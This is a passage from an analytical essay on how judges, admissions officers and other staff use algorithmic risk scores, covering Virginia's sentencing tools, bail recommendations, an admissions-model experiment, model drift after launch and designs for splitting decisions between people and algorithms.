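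Sentencing judges have several lawful aims, whereas the bail judges had only to prevent misconduct before trial, so they may overrule an algorithm even when they believe its predictions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used the Virginia tool from the previous section. Virginia introduced this risk score in July 2002 (2003 according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. The state wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to make room for violent ones. If someone's score was low enough, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

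Judges followed that recommendation 44% of the time. The tick had some influence, because people who scored just too high to get one were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than people who scored just low enough, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Yet the total number of nonviolent offenders locked up didn't fall. Judges seem to have treated the absence of a tick as a warning, so people with low scores gained at the expense of people with high ones. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

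Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the right people. Their main estimate is a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years.

Part of the reason is age. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, more than the 9 points for having been in jail or prison five times. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to spare offenders under 23 than older ones with the same score. Even so, the tool raised young people's chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) count longer sentences for young people among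 the drawbacks of strict adherence.

This leniency wastes good predictions only if the sole purpose of sentencing is to prevent crime. The racial disparity is harder to justify. Among defendants with high scores, judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black ones. In the courts that responded most to the tool, Black defendants' chance of being locked up rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants'.

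Judges also appeared to use the scores less over the years, and the tool's influence faded. In a later survey, only about half said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." An evaluation that stopped after the first year could have badly overstated the tool's lasting effect.

### Advice as cover

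Virginia's other tool, for sex offenders, had nearly the opposite of its intended effect. A high score allowed judges to give longer sentences than the guidelines otherwise recommended, while a low score changed nothing in the guidelines. But after the state introduced the tool, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the tool gave judges political cover. A judge who is lenient towards a man who then attacks someone else will face less blame if the man had an official low-risk score.

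Bail judges may react in the same way. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, as well as what the judge knows. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* formally models the same idea, treating the recommendation as a default that has a downside for the decision-maker who overrules it. If so, a court that moves the cut-off for a recommendation can change who goes to jail even if the judges learn nothing new about anyone's risk.

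The pooled evidence on risk tools is weak. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of what happened when courts and other agencies adopted such tools. The odds of incarceration were lower with a tool (an odds ratio of 0.63), and so were the odds of reoffending (0.85). For example, an incarceration rate of 50% would fall to about 39%, and a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Agencies often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, so it is hard to isolate the tool's effect. The Dane County trial, which avoids this problem, has so far found no significant effect on judges' errors.

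### Two models, one applicant

People who pay little attention to an algorithm lose the benefit of its good predictions, but they also protect others from its arbitrary ones. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a highly selective American university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two models to predict from an application whether the university would admit the applicant. One was trained on one year of past applicants and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall (AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 on one test set), but they placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

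For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers didn't know which model had produced the score. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not significantly different from zero.

The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so even an effect of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The data can't rule out an effect of that size. The experiment shows that the choice of model didn't dominate decisions, but the choice may still have mattered to some applicants.

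It also can't show how much officers relied on the scores. They may have ignored them, or used them but discounted small differences. The university admitted more high scorers than low scorers, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered. I don't think it is, because a model trained to predict admissions should show that pattern even if nobody reads its output. We also can't tell whether the officers were right, since the models predicted the university's past choices, not how well students would do.

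### After the launch

An algorithm that starts out accurate may not stay accurate, for example because information it relies on is no longer available. The same university had to replace an earlier scoring tool because it depended heavily on standardised tests, which applicants no longer had to submit after the pandemic began. The mid-Atlantic city stopped using a bail algorithm in early 2020, when staff could no longer interview defendants in person to collect the information the algorithm needed.

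More often, the algorithm still gets the same kinds of information, but they no longer predict the same risk. Suppose a court begins to send text reminders, and missed court dates fall by half. A defendant the algorithm scores at 20% now has a risk of about 10%. The algorithm may still rank people just as well, so its AUC won't reveal the problem. But a court that detains everyone scored above 15% will now jail people whose actual risk is well below that threshold.

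The usual remedy is to retrain the algorithm on recent cases, but retraining can change individual scores. In the admissions experiment, adding one older year of data barely changed the overall accuracy but gave most applicants a different score. If a court's algorithm were retrained, a defendant's risk score could rise even though nothing about his case had changed, and he could reasonably ask why.

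A working algorithm can also look like a failing one. If a hospital treats every patient the algorithm flags, and the treatment works, few of those patients will fall ill and the predicted risks will look too high. An algorithm retrained on these records would wrongly rate similar patients as low-risk, as the hospital algorithm did with asthma patients. To tell whether the algorithm is working or out of date, the hospital needs comparable patients whose care the flag doesn't affect, for example on wards where the algorithm runs but nobody sees its output.

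An algorithm's effect also depends on what staff can do when it flags someone. Research that Stevenson and Doleac cite suggests that Virginia's judges were more likely to keep a low-risk offender out of prison if their county offered an alternative, such as mental health treatment.

People also find ways around a tool. In Virginia, only about 70% of the offenders who seemed eligible for a score received one. Some of the gap comes from imperfect records, but officials told the researchers that staff were less likely to fill in the form once the prosecutor had agreed a sentence with the defence. Lee and colleagues describe fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court by Brayne and Christin, who found that algorithms tended to shift discretion to less visible parts of the work. An evaluation that counts only official overrides would miss both kinds of avoidance. But Stevenson and Doleac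 looked for signs that officials were nudging scores below the cut-off and found none.

### Ways to divide the work

An institution can share decisions between people and an algorithm in several ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Design | Who decides | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation | The algorithm, in every case | How people would fare under the algorithm alone, including those it would treat differently from present staff, and its effect on every aim it leaves out |
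| Advice | A person who has seen the recommendation | A trial that gives the advice in randomly chosen cases and lasts long enough to show whether the effect fades |
| Algorithm first, with exceptions | The algorithm, unless a person gives an approved reason | What happened after overrides, sorted by reason and by the person who made them |
| Split cases | The algorithm in some cases, a person in the others | How accurate each is on each kind of case |

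The best case for full automation comes from the bail study. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the city's algorithm, with each judge's release rate unchanged, would have prevented about 300 offences and missed court dates a year. In Virginia, however, fully automating the risk tool would have locked up many more young people, which judges clearly did not want. Automation suits decisions with a single agreed aim, and not all decisions that use risk scores have one.

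Advice is the most common design, partly because it is the easiest to introduce, since nobody has to give up any authority. That is also why it so often changes little. Advice may help more when people make their own decision first. Vasey and colleagues found that doctors improved more often in studies where they decided before seeing the software's answer. Other differences between the studies could explain this, but a hospital could test it cheaply by varying the order at random.

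Making the algorithm's answer the default puts the burden on the person who wants to override it. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when they are right more than half the time, so this burden should help if it discourages the worst ones. The evidence is mixed on whether people can tell which cases to override. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child-welfare hotline in which workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The results may differ because the hotline workers were professionals who knew things about the families that weren't in the score.

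Exceptions can also run mostly in one direction. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the algorithm in particular situations if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, almost always to recommend detention. A court can learn least from overrides of this kind, because nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released. To check them, the court would have to release a random sample of the people whom the algorithm rated safe and the officers did not. Judges might refuse to take part, even though these releases would follow the algorithm's recommendation.

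Splitting cases between an algorithm and a person is attractive when staff are short of time. The Swedish breast-screening trial did something similar, sending only the scans with the highest risk scores to two radiologists. Usually the algorithm handles the clear cases and a person gets the hard ones, but cases that are hard for the algorithm may be just as hard for the person. Suppose the algorithm makes 60 of its 170 errors in 800 clear cases and the other 110 in 200 hard ones. Splitting reduces the total to 160 if a person would make 100 errors in the hard cases, but raises it to 175 if the person would make 115. The institution can't tell from the algorithm's uncertainty whether a person would make fewer errors in those cases.

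In the bail study, no obvious kind of defendant was better left to the judges. When Angelova and colleagues divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. A court could instead let only the judges who outperform the algorithm overrule it. Judges' skill did persist to some extent. A judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in later cases. But even with around 600 cases per judge, the researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm much more reliably than they could identify which ones did.
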